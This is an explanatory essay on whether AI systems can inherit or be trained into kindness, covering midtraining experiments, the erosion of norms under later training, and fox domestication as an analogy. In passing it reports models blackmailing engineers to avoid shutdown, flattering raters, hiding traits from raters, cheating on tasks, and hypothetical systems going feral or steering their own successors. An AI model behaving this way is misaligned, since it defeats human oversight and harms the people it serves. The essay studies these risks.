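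The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and the training that makes a model an assistant. They then trained the model on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In new cases where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

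In another run, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet the two models recalled the charter's clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to say that they preferred following rules to making profit.

The researchers also raised the price of the charter's crew. The model that had seen only compatible examples kept choosing that crew, while the other model chose it less and less. The second model traded off the charter against money and gave it little weight.

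Models did learn some conduct from description. In a separate test, the researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the worked examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter and 19% after midtraining on unrelated text. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents only described the two clauses and did not show dispatchers applying them. Human writing contains many worked examples of ordinary fairness, but few of an AI system refusing an unfair instruction.

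### Whether a model can be raised like a child

Children predict what the people around them will do, but they also copy those they admire and are hurt by exclusion. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues found that three-year-olds protested when a puppet broke the rules of a game they had just learned. Drives like these make children want to adopt their group's norms, and may turn knowledge of a norm into commitment to it.

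If Anyone Builds It argues that we cannot expect to make an AI a good citizen by raising it like a child, because the effects of human culture depended on how it interacted with human brains. A different species would have reacted differently to each event, and the differences would have compounded over its history.

This is a strong argument against expecting an AI society that started from nothing to arrive at our norms. It is weaker against expecting pretraining to pass them on, because a model learns from people who have already been through that history and can copy their reactions without having the brains that produced them. The drives would matter again when the model meets situations the text does not cover, or when something pushes it to drop a norm. A person in that position may feel shame, and no one has shown that a model has anything with the same effect.

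The supplement also argues that human morality depended on luck, even given human brains. The Christian belief in equal status before God spread partly because Christians felt obliged to convert distant strangers, and it later helped to end slavery. According to the supplement, it is uncertain whether a society can remain universalist for a century or two without a religion of this kind, and it would not be shocking if only 1% of alien species cared about others as unlike them as we are. The supplement still rates universal kindness as much more likely to arise among aliens than spontaneously in an AI that has only solved artificial tasks and predicted human text.

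If universal kindness was an accident, that is a reason to copy it from human text instead of hoping that an AI will develop it independently. Pretraining can pass it on without the accident happening again. But the accident also means that less of the text expresses universal kindness, because few societies have written from a universalist point of view for long, and the same text contains the older, narrower moralities that universalism replaced.

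### Documents about compassion for animals

Concern for animals is a convenient norm for testing whether models inherit norms from text, since ordinary assistant training rarely mentions it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, had a language model write about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, in which organisations that considered the welfare of sentient beings got better results. The documents never told the reader to care about animals. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on these documents and another on questions with compassionate answers.

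Each model then answered 26 questions about topics such as farming and wildlife, and a language model graded the answers. The model trained on documents scored 76.8% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. The documents had an advantage in this comparison because they supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training, while the questions and answers supplied 0.19 million.

The effect also extended to people, though the documents never mentioned them. On a separate 15-question test, the model showed more compassion towards humans than a control trained on documents about urban density, and a difference remained after further ordinary training. In another experiment, documents that described AI assistants as compassionate had more effect than documents about animal welfare that didn't mention AI. This fits the finding of Tice and colleagues that training text about AI influences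 how models behave.

### The four tests

Pretraining only copies how often people in the text help others at a loss to themselves. Baines and colleagues' dispatcher kept to the charter as prices rose, but it was spending its employer's money and gave up nothing itself.

A model can state and endorse a norm and then act against it, as the dispatcher did after 164 contrary examples. What a model says it values is therefore weak evidence of its motives, since it was trained on people's statements of their own values. The increase in compassion towards humans is somewhat better evidence, because the documents contained no examples of those answers, but it is still based only on what the model said in reply to questions.

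*Human beneficiaries.* Human text does better on this test than reciprocity or kin selection among AI agents, because nearly all its norms concern the treatment of people. But these norms do not cover all people equally, and a model playing an AI may apply the norms that machines follow in stories.

In a human society the pressure to follow a norm rarely ends, because neighbours keep punishing people who break it and each generation learns it again. A model goes through pretraining once. Developers then change its weights for other purposes, for example through reinforcement learning on tasks, which has made language models greedy in some experiments.

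Brazilek and Tidmarsh's compassion effect did not last through much ordinary instruction training. After 2,500 examples, the model trained on documents scored 47.9% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%. Their paper lists robustness to conventional fine-tuning among its contributions, but in this comparison the documents' advantage had almost disappeared.

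In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) asked whether the subject of the later training matters. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on compassion documents and continued its training in four ways. The table gives scores on the same 30 English questions about animals.

| Further training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| 5,000 coding examples | 65.2% |
| 5,000 general helpfulness examples | 35.7% |
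| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 coding prompts | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,500 helpfulness prompts | 15.4% |

When a landowner asked about wild horses damaging his pasture, the model trained on helpfulness examples recommended culling and estimated the cost per head. The model trained on coding examples also listed culling, but mentioned fertility control, adoption and the ethical difficulties as well.

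The researchers suggest that helpfulness training interferes more because it overlaps with moral advice. Answers to farming questions that leave out animal suffering may also serve as examples of ignoring it, much like the 164 examples that undid the charter. However, the helpfulness examples were of uneven quality, and the model trained on them also did much worse on control questions about things that plainly cannot suffer, which suggests some general decline. The comparison also lacked a third subject, and the two reinforcement runs used different reward models.

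Other results conflict on whether these effects persist through later training. Tice and colleagues gave their models supervised training on 2.15 million conversations, then preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered text. The study did not test reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which developers now commonly use.

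For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model similar in size to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents written by Tice and colleagues, then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, documents about good behaviour still gave somewhat better results than documents about bad behaviour. On more realistic tests, including conversations and tasks in which a model could cheat, the two kinds of document mostly led to similar scores. In conversations, both often led to better scores than no documents. OpenAI suggests that either kind may simply draw the model's attention to alignment. If so, the documents did more to make the topic prominent than to pass on a norm.

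In Baines and colleagues' dispatch world, reinforcement learning also weakened the norms that models had learned from text. Midtraining a Gemma 4 model on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when the model then learned from worked examples, but by only 8 points when it then learned by reinforcement without writing out its reasoning. Models that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew.

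Anthropic has reported more durable effects. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addressed a problem found in earlier research, in which models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Baines and colleagues, training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour in situations the training had not covered, and the improvement could last through later reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues copied public methods, and they expect leading developers to have better ones.

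Norms may also last longer if they appear earlier in a model's training. Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about a tenth of the documents in a 500-billion-token collection. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on them only at the end. In moral dilemmas not covered in training, the first model chose the risky action about 19 percentage points less often than the second. The gap was about 4 points in a smaller pair of models, with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth as much text. The benefit shrank when the conversations used in later training did not match the voice of the reflections.

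Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found little advantage in starting early. After later training, their models chose the bad action 13.2% of the time if the documents had appeared throughout and 15.2% if only at the end. Their documents described the same situations as the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar dilemmas, so early exposure may matter mainly for applying a norm to new cases. Neither study followed its models through reinforcement learning.

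Developers may be able to foresee some of the erosion. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, rose during supervised training and fell during preference training. They could predict the changes in preference training fairly well from the data alone, before any training (a rank correlation of 0.74). Seawell and colleagues propose adding scenarios about animal welfare to the helpfulness data so that training keeps reinforcing the norm, but they have not yet tried it.

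## Preference training as domestication

Norms that a model absorbs from text often weaken in later training, depending on what people reward. Breeders have similar control over farm animals, because they decide which ones have offspring. Preference training may therefore resemble domestication more than it does the mechanisms by which altruism evolved in the wild.

### How breeding changes a trait

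Breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents' average lies above the population's average. The response, R, is how far their offspring's average lies above the population's average. Heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that reaches the offspring through their genes.

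Suppose a breeder scores foxes for tameness from 0 to 10, and the population averages 4. She breeds only from animals that average 7, so the selection differential S is 3. If the heritability h² is 0.35, the response R is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, and the next generation averages 5.05. In Price's equation, the covariance term is 3 and the transmission term is −1.95, because most of the parents' advantage came from their surroundings or chance.

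Traits that the breeder ignores can change too. If foxes that inherit one more point of tameness also inherit 0.2 more points of white fur, selection that raises tameness by 1.05 points also raises the white fur score by 0.2 × 1.05 = 0.21 points.

### The farm foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. He started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Each month until a pup was about six months old, his team tested it by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. They bred only the friendliest foxes, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females. They didn't train the foxes and kept human contact brief, so that any lasting change would come from heredity. Lyudmila Trut, who later led the experiment, estimated in 1999 that genes explained about 35% of the variation in how the foxes responded to the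 experimenter.

By the sixth generation some pups whimpered for attention and licked the researchers like dogs, so the team added an "elite" class for them. According to Trut, 18% of pups were elite in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% by the late 1990s. The selected foxes were also more likely than ordinary farm foxes to have a white patch on the head (12.4% against 0.7%) and a curled tail (9.4% against 0.8%). Floppy ears, the best-known of these traits, were hardly more common (0.23% against 0.17%).

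Many biologists took this as evidence that selecting for tameness alone produces the whole set of traits that dogs, pigs and other domestic animals seem to share. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in 2020. They traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. The farms had friendly foxes and foxes with white patches decades before Belyaev began. His founding animals were therefore already partly tame, and some of the supposed side effects were older than the experiment.

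The critique doesn't undermine the finding that tameness rose, but it shows that Belyaev made an existing disposition stronger and more common rather than creating it from wild stock. Preference training also starts with a stock that people have already shaped, since the model has learned from human text. In the experiment with invented characters, reward similarly selected among characters the model had already learned.

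### Whether competition overrides the breeder

Hendrycks argues that competition favours selfish AI systems. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. He argues that AI development meets all three.

Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions apply whoever or whatever does the selecting, but the inference to selfishness assumes blind selection, under which any trait that helps an animal survive and breed will spread. Boudry and Friederich's criterion for domestication is control of reproduction. By that criterion, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide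 which ones to build, release and withdraw.

Comparing preference training to domestication doesn't imply that the trained systems are safe, because the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. An army could select AI systems for killing, just as people have bred dogs to fight. From about 1970, Belyaev's institute bred a second line of foxes for aggression.

Hendrycks answers that no single company gets to decide. He argues that companies and governments that hand more decisions to the most effective agents will beat those that hold back, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and to have weak moral constraints. Boudry and Friederich reply that other risky technologies, including nuclear power, have become safer over the decades. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. For example, Pan Am's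 security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy.

The aviation example works because everyone can see a crash. But an assistant that flatters its users may please them for months, and users who choose between assistants favor the ones that please them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, since it can fail in many more ways and even its designers don't fully understand it. They answer that breeders worked for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. But they also mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding unintentionally reactivated a dormant gene.

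Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks less than it first appears. Much like him, they would expect selfishness to evolve if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power. They call this going feral, as when domestic animals escape and choose their own mates.

### What raters can select for

Darwin observed that people can select only on traits they can see, whereas nature acts on every internal organ. Raters likewise see only a model's text. Selecting foxes for friendly behavior also changed them internally. Trut reported that their stress hormone levels fell to about half after twelve generations. A frightened fox cannot easily act friendly, so choosing the friendliest foxes also reduced fear.

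A language model can produce friendly text in many ways. By the logic of correlated traits, training on ratings of friendliness will increase a model's concern for people only if the replies that raters prefer tend to come from concern. If polite replies come equally often from concern and from a habit of polite phrasing, choosing them strengthens both.

A capable model might also work out what its raters look for and hide whatever they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes what it should explain, because a model would already need selfish aims in order to hide them. That is a fair reply about how selfishness could begin, but it doesn't cover flattery, which can mislead raters without any hidden aim and which their ratings reinforce directly.

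Even a perfectly accurate test of tameness would not measure kindness. The researchers tested whether a fox accepted a human hand and sought human company, not whether it would give up food for a hungry person or another fox. A tame fox may be as friendly to a thief as to its keeper. The corresponding trait in an assistant is being easy to direct, which serves whoever gives the directions, including a user who wants help harming someone.

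The analogy is weakest on inheritance. Suppose a model's replies to a request average 4 for warmth, and a developer picks out some that average 7. All of them came from the same weights, so copying those weights gives replies that average 4 again. In breeding terms, the selection differential is 3 and heritability is zero. Preference training works because gradient descent changes the weights. It passes on learned behavior, as if a fox that had learned to trust people could have trusting pups as a result. Preference training consists entirely of learning, which Belyaev's team kept out of their experiment.

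Breeders keep many animals with different genes, so a breeder who has selected too hard for one trait can cross in other animals. Gradient descent overwrites a single set of weights. A developer can return to an earlier saved version, but loses everything the model learned afterwards.

### Copies that spread their risks

Brennan and colleagues study selection among the copies of one agent, which they call a lineage. In each generation, every copy chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the other 20%, and the rewarded action is the same for every copy. Copies that chose the other action leave no descendants.

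Suppose each successful copy leaves two. In five typical generations, four reward the task and one rewards conduct:

| Share of copies that do the task | How often a copy succeeds | Lineage's size after five generations, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 68% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 77% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

The lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, because the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. A copy in that lineage succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always does the task. But a lineage whose copies all do the task dies out in the first generation that rewards following the rule, which on average is the fifth.

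Splitting the copies helps because they all face the same outcome, as they might when a platform enforces a single rule. If each copy instead served a different user, and users judged independently, a lineage would grow fastest if every copy did the task. If all copies face the same outcome in half of the generations, the lineage grows fastest when 88% of copies do the task.

Breeders could also reach the 80/20 split even if no individual copy learned. If many lineages each had a fixed split, with every split from 0% to 100% equally common at first, then in one generation that rewarded the task, the lineages that favoured it would grow most. The population's average share for the task would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. A single learner that counts rewards, starting with one imaginary success for each action, would also move from 1/2 to 2/3 after one reward for the task. Brennan and colleagues prove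 that, for this simple choice, selection among the lineages and learning by one individual agree at every later step too.

In situations where people never reward the task, the best share is zero, and the counting learner approaches it. An agent that gives task and conduct fixed weights can't match this, because if the task has any weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule. In one simulation, people always enforced the rule, and training covered task values up to 3. The best fixed-weight agent broke the rule more than half the time once the task's value exceeded 3.4. The counting learner broke it about 0.7% of the time at any value within the training range. Above that range, it had nothing to count, so it fell back on its starting assumption and broke the rule half the time.

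Rewarding conduct does not make it good. If people reward breaking a rule in 80% of cases, the fastest-growing lineage will break it in 80% of cases.

### How later training undoes learned conduct

Brennan and colleagues call learning from human rewards socialization, and ask what happens when a socialized agent then trains in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. Suppose people have rewarded following a rule 100 times and never rewarded breaking it. The counting learner then breaks the rule with probability 1/102 (about 1%). After n sandbox rounds that reward breaking it, the probability is (1 + n)/(102 + n), or 11% after 12 rounds and 50% after 100.

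| Times people rewarded following the rule | Sandbox rounds until the learner breaks it half the time | Rounds until a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Deeper learning therefore takes proportionally longer to reverse, but it delays the first violation much less. The last column assumes that an evaluator checks one decision per round. If many copies of the model are running, one of them will violate the rule sooner.

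This protection comes entirely from the learner's memory of earlier results. A learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result will reverse within seven rounds in the sandbox, however long people had rewarded it for following the rule.

A developer could avoid the erosion by making the forbidden action impossible. But if people reward that action in 5% of cases, a lineage that can never take it lasts only 20 encounters with the situation on average. Brennan and colleagues would build in a prohibition when the designer is sure of the rule and otherwise let the agent learn.

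The experiments used very small networks that received two numbers, the value of the task and the importance of the rule. A network that predicted which action people would reward, and kept training on its whole history, came close to the human pattern. After 21 sandbox rounds per situation, it broke strict rules 12% of the time. The same kind of network, trained without its history, broke them more than 97% of the time after 3.5 rounds. Networks trained by policy gradient never learned to keep some rules and break others. They moved towards always taking whichever action people rewarded more often, and only those that replayed their history followed the rules in the sandbox.

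Much language model training uses policy gradients and moves on to new data at each stage, which suggests that learned behavior could be fragile in language models too. Brennan and colleagues have not tested language models, but they propose an experiment that would vary how long a model learns from people before task-only training begins.

### When AI systems design their successors

A fox breeder chooses among pups whose differences arise by chance. In Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors, people still do the selecting because they allocate computing power, but the systems determine which successors people can choose from. DNA mutations are mostly small and undirected, whereas a system could design a successor with almost nothing in common with itself.

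Long-run success then depends more on what a system's descendants are like than on the system itself. Suppose people reward system A by doubling its line's computing power, but its successors only maintain that amount. System B multiplies its line's power by 1.5, and so does every successor. After five generations, A's line has 2 times its starting power and B's has 1.5⁵ = 7.6 times. Good behaviour in A or B does not guarantee good behaviour in their successors. In fox breeding, the transmission term pulls each generation part of the way back towards the average, but here it could move the population in any direction.

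Harris shows that fitness rises to its highest reachable value under certain conditions. Even under those conditions, a single catastrophic system may appear on the way, and a high average does not protect against it. His model also excludes systems that adjust their designs after observing how people choose, as a system trying to please or deceive a breeder would.

Boudry and Friederich find self-design less worrying in one respect. They see no reason to expect the selfishness that blind selection produces, because AI systems that planned their own development would select with foresight. But breeders use foresight to get the traits they want, as humans did when they bred dogs to be friendly to humans. If AI systems took over the selecting as well as the designing, their successors would be friendly to people only if the selecting systems cared about that.

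### The four tests

Preference training reinforces help that requires a sacrifice from the model whenever raters prefer that help strongly enough to outweigh the sacrifice. In Brennan and colleagues' lineage, a copy that follows the rule has a 20% chance of leaving descendants instead of 80%. This sacrifice benefits the other copies by protecting the lineage against extinction, much as sacrifices benefit relatives in kin selection.

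The fox experiments show that selecting for behavior can change the mechanisms that produce it. In the foxes, selection reduced fear, which is different from creating kindness, and a model that no longer resists direction may likewise not care about the person directing it. Raters could select more directly for kindness by rewarding help that a user didn't ask for and might not welcome, if they could check later whether it had done any good.

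Domestication is more likely to benefit humans than any mechanism that operates only among AI systems, because people choose the selection criterion. The benefit goes first to the people who choose it. Users, developers and armies want different things, and people who have no part in the choice are protected only if those who choose consider their interests.

If breeders stopped selecting and let tame foxes mate at random, the selection differential S would be zero and the breeder's equation predicts no change. A model's learned conduct is similarly stable while its weights are fixed. Conditions that favour wariness would make the foxes wild again, just as training that rewards only finished tasks undoes a model's learned conduct. Developers who want that conduct to last have to keep rewarding it in the same training that teaches the model to finish tasks.

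## Whether kindness requires the mechanisms that produced it in humans

Training has rough counterparts to most of the evolutionary mechanisms, but those that operate among AI systems mostly leave people out. Some writers conclude that AI systems will not be kind to us. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Kin selection, reciprocity and group selection produced human kindness.
2. AI training contains no counterpart to them that covers humans.
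3. Kindness never arises, or hardly ever arises, without them.

Therefore trained AI systems will never, or hardly ever, be kind to humans.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 3. Natural selection produced flight in birds, but aircraft fly even though the factories that build them have no counterpart to natural selection. Premise 3 covers every other way kindness might arise, so facts about evolution cannot establish it. Every kind creature we know of evolved, but that would be true even if kindness arose easily in other ways, because until recently there were only evolved creatures to examine.

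The argument's best-known defenders do not quite assert premise 3. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, answers that not every mind ends up kind. Someone could accept this and still think that developers who aimed at kindness would often succeed.

*Response to nostalgebraist*, an online post, argues from a more cautious premise that if nothing in particular about a system's code or training would lead it to value kindness for its own sake, we should strongly expect that it won't. Otherwise kindness would have to appear by coincidence, or a clever enough system would have to reason its way to it, and the post argues that both are implausible. But it calls the condition a very big "if". Code or training may well contain a reason for kindness to arise, and finding out means examining particular training methods. On this argument, the absence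 of kin selection removes only one possible reason for kindness.

### How much the missing mechanisms matter

Suppose that kindness towards people could come from a counterpart to an evolutionary mechanism, from imitation of human text, or from a reward that developers designed to produce it, and that each succeeds or fails independently. Let m be the chance that the counterpart would produce kindness if it were present, and F the chance that the other two both fail. Without the counterpart, the chance of kindness falls from 1 − (1 − m)F to 1 − F, a drop of mF.

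The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula, with m at 50%.

| | Imitation works 30% of the time, design 20% | Imitation and design each work 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both fail (F) | 56% | 98% |
| Chance of kindness with the counterpart | 72% | 51% |
| Chance of kindness without it | 44% | 2% |

Two people could agree that AI training lacks the evolutionary mechanisms that produced kindness in humans, yet one could put the chance of kind AI at 44% and the other at 2%. They would disagree only about how likely imitation and design are to produce kindness.

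Imitation and design might also fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no training method can instil a motive, and that otherwise imitation works 60% of the time and design 40%, independently of each other. Their overall success rates are then 30% and 20%, the same as in the table's middle column, but the chance that both fail rises to 62%, which leaves a 38% chance of kindness.

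The formula also exposes a tension in the case against kindness. According to the summary of *If Anyone Builds It*, a rerun of primate evolution probably wouldn't reliably produce kindness and true friendship again. If so, m is small, and the absence of the mechanisms can't lower the chance of kindness by more than m. With m at 5%, the middle column would fall only from 47% to 44%. If human kindness was mostly luck, we have reason to expect it to be rare everywhere, but less reason to attribute its absence in AI to missing mechanisms.

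### Other ways to do the same work

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that our ancestors' kindness spread because it led to more children, presumably by making trust and alliances easier. But an agent can also win trust without caring about its partners, by building a record of honesty, letting them inspect its reasoning, or merging with them.

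Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up c = 1 and its partner gains b = 3. Each can read the other's plans and cooperates only if the other plans to cooperate. They earn 2 each, the same as two kind agents would, so training on reward would not favour kindness over mutual inspection. Unlike a kind agent, though, such an agent would have no reason to help a person who had nothing to offer.

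*Response to nostalgebraist* points out that companies already cooperate without valuing each other's profits for their own sake, by relying on contracts, collateral, audited accounts and track records. The post grants that two firms might both do better if they cared about each other to the right degree, because they would not need lawyers every time circumstances changed. But it predicts that advanced AI systems will manage well with contracts, or will design a joint successor that both are happy to give their resources to. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested likewise cooperated best when they could use contracts or a mediator.

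The post also cites highly capable human sociopaths as near-proof that competence does not require compassion. However, most people are not sociopaths, even though selection has had a long time to favour sociopathy. One explanation is that people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care and avoid dealing with them.

Whether a learner adopts kindness or one of its substitutes probably depends on where it starts. Nothing in a network with random weights favors kindness, but a model trained on human text has at least learned to describe it.

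### Whether the details have to match

Soares also argues that human kindness depends on many details. People adopt some of their friends' goals but not all of them, are patient for a certain time, and notice some kinds of cheating more than others. A very different mind could differ in each of these details, and we might not recognise the result as kindness. For example, we know to watch for people whom power corrupts, but an AI system might betray us in response to a different temptation that we hadn't thought to guard against.

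Robot arms work well without soft skin or a blood supply, though someone who had seen only biological arms might expect them to need both. *If Anyone Builds It* uses this comparison to suggest that AI systems may also do their work without kindness.

This analogy depends on whether kindness is more like an arm's blood or its ability to bend. Engineers who want only a working arm will leave out the blood, but they can make the arm bend with other materials if they want it to. If kindness is like bending, AI developers can produce it by other means, and they can aim for it deliberately, which evolution never did.

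How much the details matter also depends on how they combine. Suppose ten circumstances contributed to human kindness, such as tribal life and poor recognition of relatives, and another kind of mind has an independent 50% chance of sharing each one. If kindness needs all ten, the chance is 1 in 1,024. If any three are enough, it is 95%. Critics of Soares's argument think the circumstances usually listed look like separate contributions, so different circumstances could contribute to kindness in other minds. But if training made each of the ten only 10% likely, the chance of having at least three would be 7%.

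Some of the same critics argue that even a tiny amount of kindness would matter. People spend a little on protecting animals that can't help them in return, and an AI system that used a millionth of its resources on us might at least leave us alive. Soares replies that there are many ways to care a little, and most could go badly. A system might grant people's wishes as stated, even a foolish teenager's, and leave them worse off. The critics answer that ordinary kindness includes asking people what they want and changing course if they object.

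Soares argues that a system might discard kindness when it reflects on its aims, and the summary of *If Anyone Builds It* repeats this concern. Suppose a system is kind to people it can see through a camera but indifferent to everyone else. When it notices the inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to everyone or abandon it.

Reflection could erode kindness whatever its source. If only one in ten kind systems stayed kind after reflecting, the 72% and 44% in the earlier table would fall to about 7% and 4%. That would be a good reason to doubt that kindness would last in AI systems, but it would apply equally to the systems with an evolutionary counterpart.

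### Why the mechanisms might leave humans out

Hendrycks expects AI systems to reciprocate with us only while we have something to offer them. He thinks that once they are far more capable than us, they will have as little reason to cooperate with us as we have to cooperate with ravens.

On kin selection, he observes that we are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want to be in a cow's position. He states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, as requiring the cost-benefit ratio to exceed relatedness. The correct rule still supports his conclusion, since our relatedness to AI systems is zero.

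He also expects group selection to favour groups made up only of AI systems. For example, if four systems produce 10 units each and share equally, each gets 10. If they admit a person who produces 1, each member's share falls to 8.2. Such groups would be loyal to their own members and hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are.

Some people hope that intelligent systems will discover morality by reasoning. According to Hendrycks, this hope requires that moral truths exist, that reason can find them, that they are good for humans, and that the systems act on them. He doubts that we can rely on all four. A system that wanted to maximise pleasure might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy. A system that imagined not knowing which member of society it would be might not count humans as members, just as people who try this thought experiment rarely imagine being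 a cow.

Hendrycks makes a good case that the mechanisms would not cover humans if AI systems evolved without human direction, but he does not claim that this rules out kindness. He recommends well-designed rewards, an artificial conscience and institutions that restrain harmful systems. Because each can fail, he wants to use several together, which is the reasoning behind F in the formula above.

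Rewards can produce helpful behavior without any concern for those being helped. In one anecdote, a dog in Paris in 1908 got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and then another for a second rescue. After several more rescues, people discovered that the dog was pushing children into the river.

Hendrycks also fears that systems able to edit their own values would have to value only their own spread or lose to systems that did. How fast kind systems lost would depend on how much of their resources they used on kindness. Suppose a kind lineage grows 1% less per generation than its rivals. After 1,000 generations, its size relative to theirs would be about 1/23,000 of what it was at the start. If it grew only a millionth less per generation, its relative size would still be 99.9% of what it was. Competition would therefore remove generous kindness long before it removed the tiny amount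 that Soares's critics have in mind.

### Studying birds instead of breeding them

Aircraft also suggest a practical reply to the argument. The Wright brothers learned from birds without reproducing their evolution. Researchers could likewise study how children come to care about others and build a learning process that does something similar. How the process works in children would matter much more than why evolution favoured it.

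*Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* adds that we should expect to learn more from how children learn than from evolution. Children's learning happens all the time, so researchers can observe it and experiment with it, but nobody can precisely measure the pressures that shaped our ancestors' values. Developers also have more control than evolution did, because evolution could not choose a child's experiences.

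A commenter on *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* objected that many different sets of values might do equally well under human conditions of evolution and learning, and even produce similar behaviour. Yet a world that fully satisfied one set could be terrible by the standards of another. The reply was that the proposal was to work out how human values form and recreate only the important part of the process, not to rerun evolution and hope for the best. That answers the objection about evolution, but the learning process could also produce several sets of values, so the theory would have to identify which parts matter.

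Another objection is that the human process mostly produces kindness towards other humans, and few people extend it to farm animals. But understanding that process might let us improve on it, as engineers who understood flight built aircraft that could carry cargo even though birds couldn't. Selecting unusually kind people would also help. If one person in a thousand were kind enough to trust with power over weaker beings, we could find one by halving the pool of candidates about ten times, or about thirty times if it were one in a billion. But this selection starts with people, and nobody knows how much further an artificial learner would have to go.

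Sceptics also doubt that training a system among other agents would be enough to make it kind. The system would learn to predict the others and bargain with them, but it need not care about them, just as a brewer looks after yeast only for the sake of the beer. On this view, a system comes to care about others only if something in its reward makes their welfare matter to it, as innate drives do in most people.

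The behaviour observed in the experiments supports the sceptics. Yoshida and Man's agents could see that a partner was hungry but helped only when their own reward depended on the partner's state.

Sociopaths also grow up among other people. According to *Response to nostalgebraist*, which relies on memory, probably of a popular book, attempts to persuade them to be kind only taught them to manipulate others better. If that is right, neither growing up among people nor moral argument can make up for a missing drive.

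The sceptics think kindness comes from the reward, which developers write, so their view doesn't support premise 3. It does imply that kindness is unlikely to arise by accident. *Response to nostalgebraist* considers systems that learn from reward roughly as a brain does, and argues that nobody yet has a good technical plan for making them reliably kind. It sets aside current language models.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* goes further and predicts that a superintelligence will by default lie and steal whenever it gains by doing so, and will not care who dies. It maintains this despite apparent counterevidence from humans and language models. "By default" here means without techniques that nobody has invented yet, so the prediction leaves open whether developers could design kindness.

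### A mechanism without kindness to humans

Even if training reproduced an evolutionary mechanism perfectly, the result might not be kind to humans, since sociopaths have the same evolutionary history as everyone else. Hendrycks notes that a tendency to favour our own kin also strengthened racism and xenophobia, so the process that gave people some of their kindness also helped to limit it.

A mechanism in AI training could make a model loyal only to its copies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that team rewards make a model truly care about its copies and, if so, a 10% chance that this care extends to people. The chance that team rewards make the model kind to people is then 5%, the value of m that made little difference above.

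An AI's loyalty to its copies could also be worse for people than selfishness. In the earlier fishing pond example, the more the agents cared about one another, the more willing they became to block the villagers' stream.

If loyalty to copies made it harder to instil concern for people, the mechanism could lower the overall chance of kindness. If it halved the chances that imitation and design succeed, to 15% and 10%, and m were 5%, the chance of kindness would be 27%, compared with 44% if training had no such mechanism.

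Whether an AI system's care extends to people may depend on which cues trigger it. People respond to some animals almost as they do to friends or children, but those who run factory farms don't respond to their animals that way. An AI system whose social instincts formed among other AI systems might respond to people in either way.

An experiment could test whether a mechanism is necessary for kindness and whether it is sufficient. Researchers would train some copies of a pretrained model on their own rewards, some on a team reward shared only with copies, and some on a team reward that also counted people's welfare. They would then fix the weights and measure how much each model gave up for a copy, a different model and a person when no reward depended on its choice.

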